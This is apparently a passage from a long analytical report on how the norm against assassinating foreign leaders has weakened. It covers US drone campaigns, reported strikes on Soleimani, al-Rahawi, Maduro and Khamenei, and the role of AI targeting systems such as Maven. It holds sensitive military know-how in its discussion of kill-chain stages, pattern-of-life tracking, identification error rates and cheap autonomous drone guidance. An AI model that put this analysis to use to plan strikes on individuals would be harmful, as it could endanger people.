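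American officials were also still reluctant to do the same. After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in 1998, President Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. CIA officials later testified that they had understood they could kill him only during a credible attempt to capture him. One senior officer said he would have refused an order simply to kill bin Laden. But the administration considered military strikes on him lawful self-defence, so the reluctance was mostly about using the CIA.

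Quinn and Banka believe that the ban tightly constrained the government until 2001, whereas Trenta argues that the Reagan administration had already stripped it of much of its force. Trenta's argument is stronger for foreign leaders, whom Quinn and Banka deliberately leave out of their study. But the officers who hesitated over bin Laden evidently did not feel free to act on Sporkin's opinion, so the legal interpretation of the ban seems to have loosened well before the people who would have had to do the killing changed their habits.

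The attacks of 11 September changed those habits within days. A week before the attacks, CIA director George Tenet had said it would be "a terrible mistake" for the agency to operate armed drones. On 15 September he presented President Bush with a plan to hunt and kill al-Qaeda members anywhere in the world. The agency drew up a list of about two dozen people and later received permission to add names without asking the president. The first armed drone mission took place over Afghanistan on 7 October.

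Armed drones solved a practical problem that had discouraged earlier administrations. Late in the Clinton years, an unarmed CIA drone spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, but the military needed five hours to prepare a missile strike, and he got away. An armed drone could watch a target and strike it without risking an American pilot's death or capture. Quinn and Banka argue that the technology gave officials an incentive to interpret the rules more permissively. But the administration had also prepared special forces and contractors for such missions, so drones alone don't explain its decision.

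On 3 November 2002 a CIA drone killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, an al-Qaeda operative, and five other people in Yemen. It was the first American targeted strike of the campaign outside a conventional battlefield. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, praised it on television, angering Yemen's government, which had agreed to claim the strike as its own. The United States kept criticising Israel's targeted killings in public, while officials privately admitted that their own programme relied on the same legal rationale.

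Officials also changed what they called the killings. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, recalled that Bush loosened the ban further in early 2002, reasoning that such a killing in wartime was war and not assassination. Robert Grenier, a senior CIA counterterrorism official, later acknowledged that the government now called self-defence what it would have called assassination before the attacks. Officials also broadened the meaning of "imminent". A Justice Department memo from the Obama years said that an operational leader of al-Qaeda could pose an imminent threat even without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. Michael Hayden, who had run the CIA under Bush, said that no government agreed with the American legal rationale "except for Afghanistan and maybe Israel".

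The number of US drone strikes rose quickly. Outside researchers counted 46 to 48 under Bush, most of them in his last year. President Obama authorised 52 in his first year and 128 in the next. By the end of his presidency, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted 563 in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. In Pakistan alone, the New America Foundation counted 355 strikes and estimated that they killed 1,933 to 3,095 people, including 129 to 162 civilians. Some of the strikes were not targeted killings, because the CIA attacked people for how they behaved without knowing who they were. The CIA's Counterterrorism Center meanwhile grew from 300 employees to 2,000.

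None of the US strikes on armed groups killed a head of state or government, so they did not directly breach the norm against killing foreign leaders. But they left the United States with a permanent organisation for hunting individuals, a loose definition of an imminent threat and a public used to targeted killing.

### Explanations of the change

Quinn and Banka mainly try to explain how a forbidden practice became ordinary without anyone persuading the public that it should. Their answer is "quasi-secrecy". A government changes its policy in secret, and when reporters reveal the change, officials refuse to confirm or deny it. The officials then leak flattering details about the programme, which remains classified. If opposition is still weak, they admit to the practice and defend it.

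The Obama administration followed roughly this path. Robert Gibbs, Obama's first press secretary, was told not to acknowledge that the drone programme existed. In 2011 John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, joked that if the CIA had such a programme, it would surely be very careful with it. He admitted in April 2012 that the government carried out targeted strikes, and the government released casualty figures in 2016, to little reaction. By the time officials were willing to debate the policy, people assumed the debate had already taken place. A poll early in 2012 had found 83 percent support for the policy.

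Lester and Lacquement (2019), in *Article Review 117*, object that Quinn and Banka do not prove that anyone intended this result, and that they rely on a single American case. The first objection is weak, since Quinn and Banka say explicitly that they are not claiming a deliberate strategy. The reviewers' alternative explanation, that drones were a new weapon in a war Congress had authorised, is more damaging because it could explain public support without secrecy. The bin Laden raid of 2011 supports the reviewers. Obama announced it at once and Americans celebrated, which suggests that a government may not need quasi-secrecy when the target is hated enough. *Not completely the new normal*, a study of how Human Rights Watch resisted targeted killing, treats bin Laden's death as the opening for a new norm in favour of the practice.

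In *How Norms Die* (2014), Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, looked at the same events and put more weight on who upholds a norm. He argued that the best guardians of norms that restrain force are professionals who expect to act consistently over many years, such as career officers and lawyers. In a democracy, a frightened public and politicians who appeal to the public interest can override these professionals. McMahon's resistance to Casey, the CIA's hesitation over bin Laden, and the speed with which that hesitation ended in September 2001 all fit this account. Kutz expected such norms to remain precarious in democracies but thought they could be revived, as Obama had arguably done with the norm against torture in 2009. A reply in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2014) argued that Kutz was more likely to be right about torture than about assassination.

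*Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (2018) gives another reason why the norm against assassination is fragile, by comparing it with the norm favouring nuclear disarmament. Disarmament belongs to a group of related norms within the non-proliferation regime, which can help it survive a challenge. The ban on assassinating foreign adversaries is not part of such a regime.

In his 2017 article *Friction, not erosion*, Mathias Großklaus traced the dispute over the norm to friction between sovereignty and liberal values, rather than to simple decay. Sovereignty protects a ruler as the representative of a state, however he behaves, while liberal values direct attention to individuals, including what they have done and whom they have harmed. If this friction drives the change, protection should weaken most for leaders whom other governments can describe as criminals, and hold for the rest.

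*Membership has its Privileges* (Keating 2022) made the most reassuring forecast. Other scholars feared that cheap drones and muted criticism would lead states to use targeted killing against one another. Keating replied that states form a society whose members grant each other privileges, and that this society keeps the practice from spreading to its members. Few governments had protested against the American strikes, but the people killed were violent non-state actors, who were outside the society and lacked its protection. If that was right, even thousands of drone strikes on militants would be little guide to the safety of presidents.

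### Soleimani, al-Rahawi and Maduro

The killing of Qassem Soleimani in 2020 was already a problem for the firewall when Keating's article appeared, because Soleimani was a general of a recognised state. The United States claimed the strike immediately, so quasi-secrecy played no part. No panic like that of 2001 preceded the strike, although Kutz's account would lead us to expect one.

The American justification, however, shows why the firewall was weaker than it looked. As Al Majalla's *From Khamenei to Maduro* explains, the administration presented Soleimani's killing as anticipatory self-defence and placed it in the same framework as its strikes on terrorists. That framework went back to the 1989 interpretation. It helped that the United States had already put both Soleimani and Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in which he served, on its terrorism lists. The government that wanted to kill him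 had therefore also decided that he was outside the protected group. The administration soon dropped its claim that he posed an imminent threat. In Congress, most Democrats complained about the misuse of war powers rather than about assassination.

Keating's argument partly holds here. The different reactions that Duroy and Trenta pointed to suggest that other governments still distinguished a state official from a terrorist suspect, although this distinction did not stop the strike.

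On 28 August 2025 an Israeli air strike on Sanaa killed Ahmed al-Rahawi, the prime minister of the Houthi government in Yemen, and several of his ministers. Israel acknowledged the strike and presented it as part of its war with the Houthis, who had been firing missiles and drones at Israel. Al-Rahawi is at best a borderline case of a foreign leader. His government ran the capital and governed much of Yemen's population, but almost no state recognised it, and Yemen's recognised government had its own prime minister. Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, the Houthis' leader, also held the real power among them. Keating could fairly say that al-Rahawi was outside the society of states. The Church Committee's draft law would still have protected him in peacetime, because it covered officials of unrecognised governments.

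The killing still went further than the US drone campaigns. The United States had justified its strikes by what each target was supposedly doing as a fighter, but many cabinet members are civilians who run schools or roads. Israel had long killed the commanders of armed groups, but this time it attacked something much closer to a civilian government.

The United States captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. The raid removed a leader without killing him, so it did not breach the norm against killing leaders, but it did breach the custom that protects a serving head of state from arrest by another country. An armed raid on a president's residence also carries an obvious risk of killing him. The administration argued that it had never accepted Maduro as the legitimate president, because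 of credible accusations of fraud in Venezuela's 2018 election, and that American prosecutors had already charged him. The capture had a precedent, since the United States had used much the same combination of non-recognition and a drug case against Panama's Manuel Noriega 36 years earlier.

Großklaus's account fits these three cases best. Each attacker described its target as a terrorist, a member of an illegitimate government or a criminal, and none claimed a general right to kill or seize other countries' leaders. Keating was right that membership in the society of states mattered, but the attackers decided for themselves who was a member. Maduro governed a UN member state, but that did not protect him once the United States had declared him a usurper.

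### How much of this depended on AI?

Very little of this weakening depended on AI. Lawyers and officials created the exceptions of 1986 to 2003, and the air strikes relied on ordinary intelligence about where the target might be sleeping. The drone campaigns relied on cameras, satellite links, missiles and people watching the video. Leaked documents show that the US National Security Agency experimented with machine learning on Pakistani phone records during those years, but no public evidence connects the experiment to a particular killing.

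There is no good public evidence that AI made a difference to the strike on Soleimani either, and Israel has not said whether AI helped to find al-Rahawi's meeting. The exception is the capture of Maduro, in which American forces reportedly used an AI model. By then the United States had been reinterpreting its assassination ban for more than forty years, so AI cannot explain why the restraint began to weaken. AI could matter more for locating leaders. Qaddafi and Hussein survived because their attackers did not know exactly where they were.

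## How can AI help find and strike one person?

Machine learning can help locate a leader because it can go through far more video, photographs and phone records than analysts have time for. The attacks on Qaddafi and Hussein failed because of problems locating them. Machine learning helps much less with obtaining those records or getting a weapon to a defended building in a hostile capital.

### The stages of a strike

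Armed forces break a strike into stages, often called a kill chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. When the target is one person, that means finding a trace of him, confirming his identity, following him, deciding whether and how to attack, striking, and checking the result. According to the ministry, AI mainly shortens these stages and replaces none of them. Disrupting any one stage stops the whole chain, so a leader in hiding needs to disrupt only one.

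Targeting a leader starts with someone wanting him dead. Vestner (2024) explains in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that American and NATO doctrine begins with the commander's objectives, before anyone develops a target. The doctrine also distinguishes planned strikes, on targets already known to exist, from dynamic strikes on targets of opportunity. Killing a leader usually involves some of each, because a government may choose him years in advance but learn where he is only an hour before he moves on.

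Armed forces find targets using computer vision, software that learns to recognise objects from labelled images. The Ukrainian ministry reports that its Avengers software, trained on 5 million labelled frames, goes through more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70 percent of enemy military equipment in real time. These figures cover tanks, guns and other equipment, and items of the same type look much alike. No comparable set of images exists for one president's movements.

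Identification means comparing a face or voice with stored samples, or linking a phone to the person who carries it. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, says it has collected 10 billion images of faces, including 2 billion from Russian social media, and it has offered its services to Ukraine. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's reliability as unclear. Heads of state are already widely recognised, so such a database is probably more useful for identifying the people around them.

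Tracking relies on pattern-of-life analysis, which infers a person's habits and likely whereabouts from records of movement, contacts and communications. Analysts used to do this by watching a house for weeks. Software can do it for thousands of people at once, so it can help locate a leader who never uses a phone by tracking the guards and aides who do. Israel reportedly used such software against Iran's leaders.

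At the decision stage, software can summarise intelligence, rank targets and suggest weapons. Vestner argues that using such software will make the law of targeting more exact, because a program needs a clear threshold where the law refers only to what a reasonable commander would think. That may be true of routine targets, but it would have settled little about Khamenei. Milanovic and Schmitt disagreed about why he was a lawful target, and a programmer would have had to choose between their explanations.

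The strike may need little AI. An ordinary guided bomb can hit a building if the attacker knows the coordinates. Machine learning matters more in the last stretch of a drone's flight, when the target may move or jamming may cut the link to the pilot. Software can then compare images from before and after the strike to identify what collapsed, but images of the rubble do not show who was inside.

How much AI's speed helps depends on which step causes the delay. Arranging artillery fire by hand could take Ukrainian troops 15 to 20 minutes or more, so automatic detection helps them a good deal. Faster analysis would not have helped against bin Laden in the late 1990s, because the delay was in preparing the missiles.

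### Maven

The best-documented system of this kind is the Pentagon's Project Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to sort drone footage from the Middle East and pick out possible militant hideouts, as Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Google was its first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it.

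The military was already using Maven by then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to date the software's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. It also describes Maven's role in October 2019, when American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most of the surveillance was on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, he and his two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

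Maven correctly detected a vehicle that night, but it could not determine who was inside, and the commander had little time to find out.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced there, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This is a fair challenge to officials' promises that AI makes war more precise, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

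The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can also propose which unit should attack a target, from which direction and with what munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems for this work.

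In late 2024 the military added Claude, Anthropic's language model. Users could then ask the system to list targets by category, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike it could read the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, because of what Klare describes as its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were preparing in September 2026 to move all classified AI work off the company's models by October. OpenAI and other companies are taking Anthropic's place, so the dispute has not ended the use of language models in targeting.

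Maven has also grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a contract meant to give Maven thousands of users at five American commands. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official told a conference Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. At the same conference, Stanley said Maven had helped the United States strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

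Officials who praise Maven mostly cite its speed and volume. Maven's target categories include "senior commander", but none of the officials Klare quotes credits the system with finding a particular leader.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system because a person still orders the strike, however much of the preparation the software does. David Deptula, the principal planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it.

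Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop criticising "military AI" in general, because the faults of one type of system often do not apply to another. For example, the main danger with software that recommends targets is that a tired officer approves a bad recommendation, but with a weapon that selects its own target, there may be no officer who could stop it.

The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice. Israel used a system called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and according to Gault (2026) in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, the military did not vet those lists thoroughly. Lavender counts as decision support because someone still had to approve the attacks, but a person who approves a target without checking it is barely making a decision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,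 argues that the American definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets as well as the munition. That definition would at least put systems like Lavender under the same scrutiny as armed robots, but it would also make it harder to say whether a person had decided on a given strike.

Autonomous weapons have killed people in Ukraine on at least two reported occasions. In 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in a mode that let them search for targets and attack without a connection to an operator. The forces then inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, gave this account at a press event two years later (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian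 soldiers*, 2026). He had a product to promote, but he was also admitting to something that Ukraine's rules forbid.

In the other case, which has physical evidence, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had directed it to the station, and software that had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks was to choose the exact target during the final approach. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded beside it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays reporting by *The New York Times*, which drew on Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage.

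Neither weapon was set to find a named person. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), who argues for a treaty in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the Russian operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Fakhrizadeh's killers targeted one man, but they reportedly used a remote-controlled gun.

Ukrainian forces have been wary of fully autonomous targeting. An analyst interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (March 2025) described software classifying a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the mistake convinced those involved that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. The defence ministry still says that a human makes the final decision, although by mid-2026 Ukrainian officials were discussing with arms companies whether to relax the rule.

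### Why identification is hard

When a system searches for one person among millions, most of the matches it reports can be wrong even if it classifies almost everyone correctly. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose an intelligence service is looking for one man in a city of 9 million and compares every resident's face with his photograph. Even if the software wrongly matches only 1 person in 100,000, the search returns about 90 strangers along with the man himself, so a match picked at random has roughly a 1 percent chance of being him.

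The service then checks those matches against a second source, such as voice recordings, that wrongly matches 1 person in 100. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, the check reduces the 90 strangers to an average of about 0.9. At least one stranger would still remain on the list in about six out of ten such searches, which is too often to justify dropping a bomb.

Independence is a strong assumption. The value of the second source depends on how often it is wrong about the people the first source already got wrong. If it repeats half of those mistakes, 45 strangers remain, and if it repeats them all, 90 remain and the service has grown more confident without learning anything. Sources can easily share mistakes without anyone noticing. A phone record and a car's movements may seem to confirm each other, but if the driver is carrying the leader's phone, both follow the driver.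 Two databases may also have copied the same mislabelled photograph.

The example also assumes, generously, that the man is in the city and that both sources recognise him. If each source independently recognises him 90 percent of the time, both do so in only 81 percent of searches, and the service discards the right man in nearly one in five. If he has gone abroad, everyone left on the list is the wrong person. A system that monitors street cameras makes a new comparison whenever someone walks past, so the mistakes accumulate from day to day.

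The easiest way to reduce false matches is to search fewer people. If an informant reports that the man is in a compound with 500 others, the same face-matching software would produce an average of 0.005 false matches, even without a second source. If the tip is true, it can therefore improve accuracy more than a better algorithm would.

### Where the methods fail

Software cannot correct outdated information. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use, and the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was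 a likelier cause than the new technology. A person may have failed to update the map, and a fast system gives everyone else less time to notice the error, so both could have contributed.

An enemy can also plant false data. Leaders have long used doubles and decoy convoys, and sending a phone somewhere without its owner is a modern version of this. Machine learning may spot a clumsy deception because it does not fit the usual pattern, but a deception kept up for a long time is harder to catch because it becomes part of the pattern the software learns.

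Predictions from past behaviour also fail when behaviour changes. A leader who expects an attack cancels meetings, sleeps somewhere new and keeps phones away from him, so pattern-of-life analysis is probably least reliable in the middle of a war. It should work best before fighting starts, while the target still keeps to his routine. A government that can reliably locate an enemy leader therefore has a reason to strike early.

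The people who are supposed to catch these errors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Laurent Gisel, a legal expert at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault that people trust such systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as most soldiers in a war are. A strike on a leader gets more scrutiny than a strike on one of thousands of targets on a list. But the officials reviewing it must decide quickly because the leader may leave at any moment, and they may badly want to approve it.

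The most basic limit is that software can analyse a city's cameras or phone network only if an intelligence service has gained access to them through hacking, bribery or a friendly supplier. To find targets who avoid electronics, the service often needs human sources. Kurdish commanders in Syria said that an informant inside al-Baghdadi's circle had led the Americans to him. In Shabibi's account of the raid, Maven's contribution was to spot a passing vehicle.

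### Why a leader differs from a battlefield target

Generating battlefield targets is a problem of volume. There are thousands of tanks, radars and launchers, many look alike, and developers have millions of labelled images for training models. An attacker who hits a decoy wastes a missile but can try again the next day. A mistake may do terrible harm to people, as at Minab, but the campaign continues.

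A protected leader has a whole security service working to hide him. Recognising him is easier than learning which building he will be in, on which floor and at what time, early enough to get a weapon there. The risk of a false match therefore becomes a risk of striking the wrong place or at the wrong time. At Dora Farms, the attackers knew what Hussein looked like but were unsure where he was.

Mistakes also do more damage. A failed attempt warns the leader, may expose the informant or hacked network that located him, and can start a war without removing him. A service may therefore have only one or two chances, far too few to measure how accurate its predictions are. The Ukrainian ministry can state a detection rate for tanks because its software has analyzed so many of them, but no one has enough cases to give an honest equivalent for presidents.

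For these reasons, Maven's 13,000 targets are poor evidence that AI can find a head of state. They are better evidence that AI can help indirectly. When software does the routine sorting, a service can assign more of its best analysts to one man for months, and those analysts can search records they would once have ignored.

### Which capabilities are spreading?

The hardware that guides a weapon in the last stage of a strike is becoming cheap. Ukrainian experts have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer for robots that costs several hundred dollars, in the wreckage of Russian drones and in a new cruise missile. Nvidia says it does not sell the part in Russia, but resellers do, and the company cannot trace every unit. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small add-on modules that recognise a target and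 steer towards it, and that fit both small racing-style drones and long-range ones. Export controls did not keep this technology from Russia and are unlikely to keep it from a smaller state or a well-funded armed group.

Companies also now sell some identification tools, such as face recognition and satellite imagery, so a small state can buy a version of what only a superpower had twenty years ago. An armed group may need no AI at all to find a leader, because it can use a public video of his visit or its own people in the crowd. In August 2018, explosive drones went off near a military parade in Caracas while Maduro was speaking. He was unhurt, but his attackers had known where he would be because he was appearing in public.

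Autonomous drones might also make such attacks easier to deny. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link make attribution harder. Such deniability would have appealed to the CIA officers who plotted against Castro. But the drones may still leave evidence. In the Zaporizhzhia case, specialists who examined the drones' computing modules found unencrypted images of the terrain and code that listed the objects to attack. A more careful attacker would presumably encrypt the data, but investigators could still examine wreckage, supply chains and motives.

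A large intelligence service is much harder to copy. Finding a leader who stays out of sight takes years of recruiting informants and breaking into networks, and enough analysts who know the country. It may also take secure computers for training models on classified data, which the Pentagon cannot do in commercial data centres. Even the Pentagon says it lacks such computers. Striking the leader deep inside his own country usually requires aircraft or missiles that can get through its air defences, and weapons heavy enough to reach a bunker. Agents nearby can launch a cheap drone that avoids the air defences, but it cannot destroy a bunker, and the agents have to get into position first.

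Cheap drones are making presidents who appear before crowds more exposed to small states and armed groups, while better intelligence is making leaders who hide more exposed to a few powerful states. If Thomas was right about why great powers supported the norm, the drones give them a new reason to keep supporting it, even though they also have a new reason to break it now that their intelligence is better.

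## What did AI contribute to the killing of Iran's supreme leader?

AI probably helped Israel sort the surveillance data it used to follow Khamenei's guards and advisers. Israeli officials have told several news organisations that it did. But no public evidence shows that software found Khamenei on the morning of 28 February 2026. He might well have died that day without AI, since the Americans reportedly had a human source and he stayed above ground at a well-known address. AI may have mattered more in the following weeks, when Israel hunted hundreds of other officials.

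Nearly all of this rests on anonymous officials, most of them from the two governments that carried out the attack.

### The strike

Israeli intelligence had monitored Khamenei and his closest advisers, known as the Group of Five, for much of the previous year. They met almost every week, not always in secure places, an Israeli security official said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. Officials had raised the possibility of bombing the group before the twelve-day war of June 2025, but Israel and the United States agreed that Iran's nuclear programme came first. The plan for the 2026 war put the group among the first targets.

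The CIA was tracking Khamenei too. According to a New York Times account, republished as The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026), the Americans had learned during the June war how he communicated and moved under pressure. The agency then found out that he would join a meeting of senior officials at the leadership compound in central Tehran on the morning of Saturday 28 February. The United States and Israel had planned to attack at night, so they changed the time. Israeli officials gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the meeting itself had moved from the evening to the morning and that Israel had obtained this information. Both versions could be true, and each country's officials have an obvious reason to stress their own part.

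The Israeli and American militaries tried to hide how soon the attack would come. NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Israeli generals kept their cars out of their usual parking spots at headquarters. American warplanes sat in southern Israel as a distraction while Israeli jets prepared at a base in the north.

The jets took off at about 6 a.m. Israeli time, and their missiles hit the compound at about 9.40 a.m. Tehran time. American cyber operations had already disrupted Iranian communications and sensors. Israel also interfered with about a dozen phone masts near the compound so that anyone calling to warn Khamenei's guards would get a busy signal, according to a Financial Times investigation republished by The Irish Times as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). In the same investigation, a former Israeli intelligence official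 said up to 30 munitions were used. Satellite images examined in Factnameh's *How Was Ali Khamenei Killed?* show damage concentrated in one cluster of buildings, but they do not establish which weapon caused it.

Khamenei was apparently not in the room with his commanders. The New York Times reported that he was in a nearby building, and Israeli officials said he was with his family on an above-ground floor of his residence. The attackers therefore knew from the meeting when he would be at the compound, but they still had to know which building he was in or hit several at once.

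The strike also killed the defence minister, the commander of the Revolutionary Guard, the head of the armed forces, the head of the defence council and at least a dozen other senior figures. Khamenei's daughter, daughter-in-law and at least one grandchild reportedly died as well. His son Mojtaba, who later succeeded him, was badly injured but survived, partly because he had stepped into a garden. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he climbed out through rubble and spent three days cut off from other senior leaders (i24NEWS, *Araghchi recounts Israeli and US strike that killed former Supreme Leader*, 2026).

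### Who did what

Before the war, Israeli and American commanders agreed that Israel would hunt Iran's leaders. American officials told reporters that the arrangement reflected what each military did best and had nothing to do with legal obstacles. Ariel Levite, an expert on Israeli security at the Carnegie Endowment, described the American attitude as "we can't kill them, but we'll be more than happy if you do."

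The United States still supplied intelligence on Khamenei's position and helped clear the way for the Israeli jets. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that American intelligence had "enabled" the strike. This matters because Executive Order 12333, the American ban on assassination, also forbids indirect participation. If the killing counted as an assassination, letting an ally fire the missile would not satisfy the order.

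Khamenei was the only head of state killed, but by late March the Israeli military counted more than 250 other "senior Iranian officials" killed since the opening strike, or about eight a day. It is unclear how senior an official had to be to be included in Israel's count. The best-known victims included the commander of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and Ali Larijani, the security chief. Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) describes Larijani's death as probably Iran's biggest loss after Khamenei.

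The campaign also had failures. Iran's top intelligence officer escaped strikes that killed many of his senior colleagues. In early March Israel destroyed the Assembly of Experts' headquarters in Qom, expecting dozens of members to be there discussing the succession, but they had met online and were unhurt. An Israeli defence official said the aim had been to stop the meeting rather than kill the members. If so, the strike still failed, because the members no longer needed the building to meet.

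### How strong is the evidence about AI?

The best-supported claim is that Israel used software to search large amounts of stolen Iranian data for clues about leaders' movements. Senior Israeli officials described a new, classified AI platform built to do this and called it one of the most consequential advances in espionage of the past decade. Its data came from street cameras, payment systems and the central hubs that Iran had forced its internet traffic through. Iran built those hubs so it could cut off its citizens' internet access, but they also carried the messages of guards, advisers and relatives.

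Other reporters heard similar accounts. An Israeli source quoted in a CNN report, carried by ABC15, described an AI-powered "target production machine" that turned intercepted calls, satellite images, informants' reports and other data into a 14-digit grid coordinate. People then had to validate its recommendations. Two sources told the Financial Times that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, and that algorithms had used the footage to build files on where the guards lived, when they worked, how they travelled and whom they usually protected. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) also cites two sources on the use of hacked cameras, one of whom said algorithms were used in much the same way.

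These reports support each other, but they may not be fully independent, because the reporters could have talked to some of the same officials. The officials may also prefer to credit cameras and software, because that draws attention away from informants and makes surviving leaders afraid of their phones. The descriptions also don't quite match, as the CNN source said engineers had developed the system over the past decade, whereas the officials in the Inquirer called their platform new. They may have meant two systems, or a recent upgrade to an old one.

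It is also unclear how much of the software was AI. The Financial Times investigation mentions social network analysis, a mathematical method that represents people as points and their contacts as links to find the people who hold the network together. Analysts used it long before modern machine learning. Omer Benjakob, who covers cybersecurity for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, told NPR only that Israel "used, or very likely used" advanced data processing that a layman would call AI.

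None of these accounts establishes that the platform located Khamenei that morning. The closest claim came from a senior Israeli defence official, who told NPR that the warplanes had located Khamenei thanks to hacked traffic cameras. A traffic camera cannot see into a residence, so the official presumably meant that the footage showed Khamenei's guards or visitors arriving. Software or an analyst watching the footage may have spotted them.

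#### Claude and Maven

The evidence that American forces used AI is good for the wider air campaign but poor for the killing of Khamenei. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that President Trump launched the attack with the help of Anthropic's tools, hours after ordering the government to stop using them. People familiar with the matter said that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. The command would not say which systems it was using against Iran. The article does not mention Claude finding Khamenei, choosing the hour of the attack or helping the Israelis.

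Some later versions of the story claimed more. The headline of The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic’s Claude and CIA Intelligence* credits Claude with helping to time the strike. The article combines the Wall Street Journal's report on Claude with the New York Times account of the CIA's work, but only the Times account explains the timing, and it does not mention AI.

The Washington Post's report, summarised in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), describes Claude as embedded in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, which helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, two people said that the combined system had suggested hundreds of targets before the war, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. Khamenei's compound could have been on that list, but its location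 was well known, so listing it would not have required AI, and it was harder to know when he would be there.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, November 2026) includes Khamenei among the targets struck with Maven's help but gives no source for including him. O'Connor may have counted the Israeli strike on Khamenei among the first day's 1,000 targets. Without a source, the claim is weak evidence that Maven had any role in the killing.

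#### Did a model predict where Khamenei would be?

This reporting does not support the claim that an AI model predicted Khamenei's movements, and no official quoted in it said that one did. The New York Times account says the United States had improved its ability to "predict his movements", but attributes this to what the Americans had learned about his behaviour in June. Good analysts can make such predictions from a diary and a few informants. Factnameh mentions "probabilistic modelling", but that passage describes how such targeting works in general, referring to a US Army intelligence manual, and does not draw on anyone involved in the operation. According to Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026), President Trump wrote that Khamenei had been unable to avoid American intelligence and "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems", but he did not say what the systems were.

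### The June 2025 strikes and the capture of Maduro

At the start of the twelve-day war in June 2025, Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists and senior officers within minutes. A second Israeli source told CNN that those strikes drew on the same capabilities as the attack on Khamenei.

The methods varied. According to ProPublica, Israeli hackers sent Iran's top commanders a fake message calling them to a meeting in an underground bunker, where a precision strike killed 20 people. The trick required access to Iranian communications and a convincing message, but it avoided the hardest problem in targeting individuals because the attackers chose where their victims would be. Killing Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, depended much more on live tracking. A former senior Israeli officer said the attackers adjusted the strike as Hajizadeh moved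 from an office to a nearby apartment. Fast software could well have helped with that, but the officer did not say whether it had.

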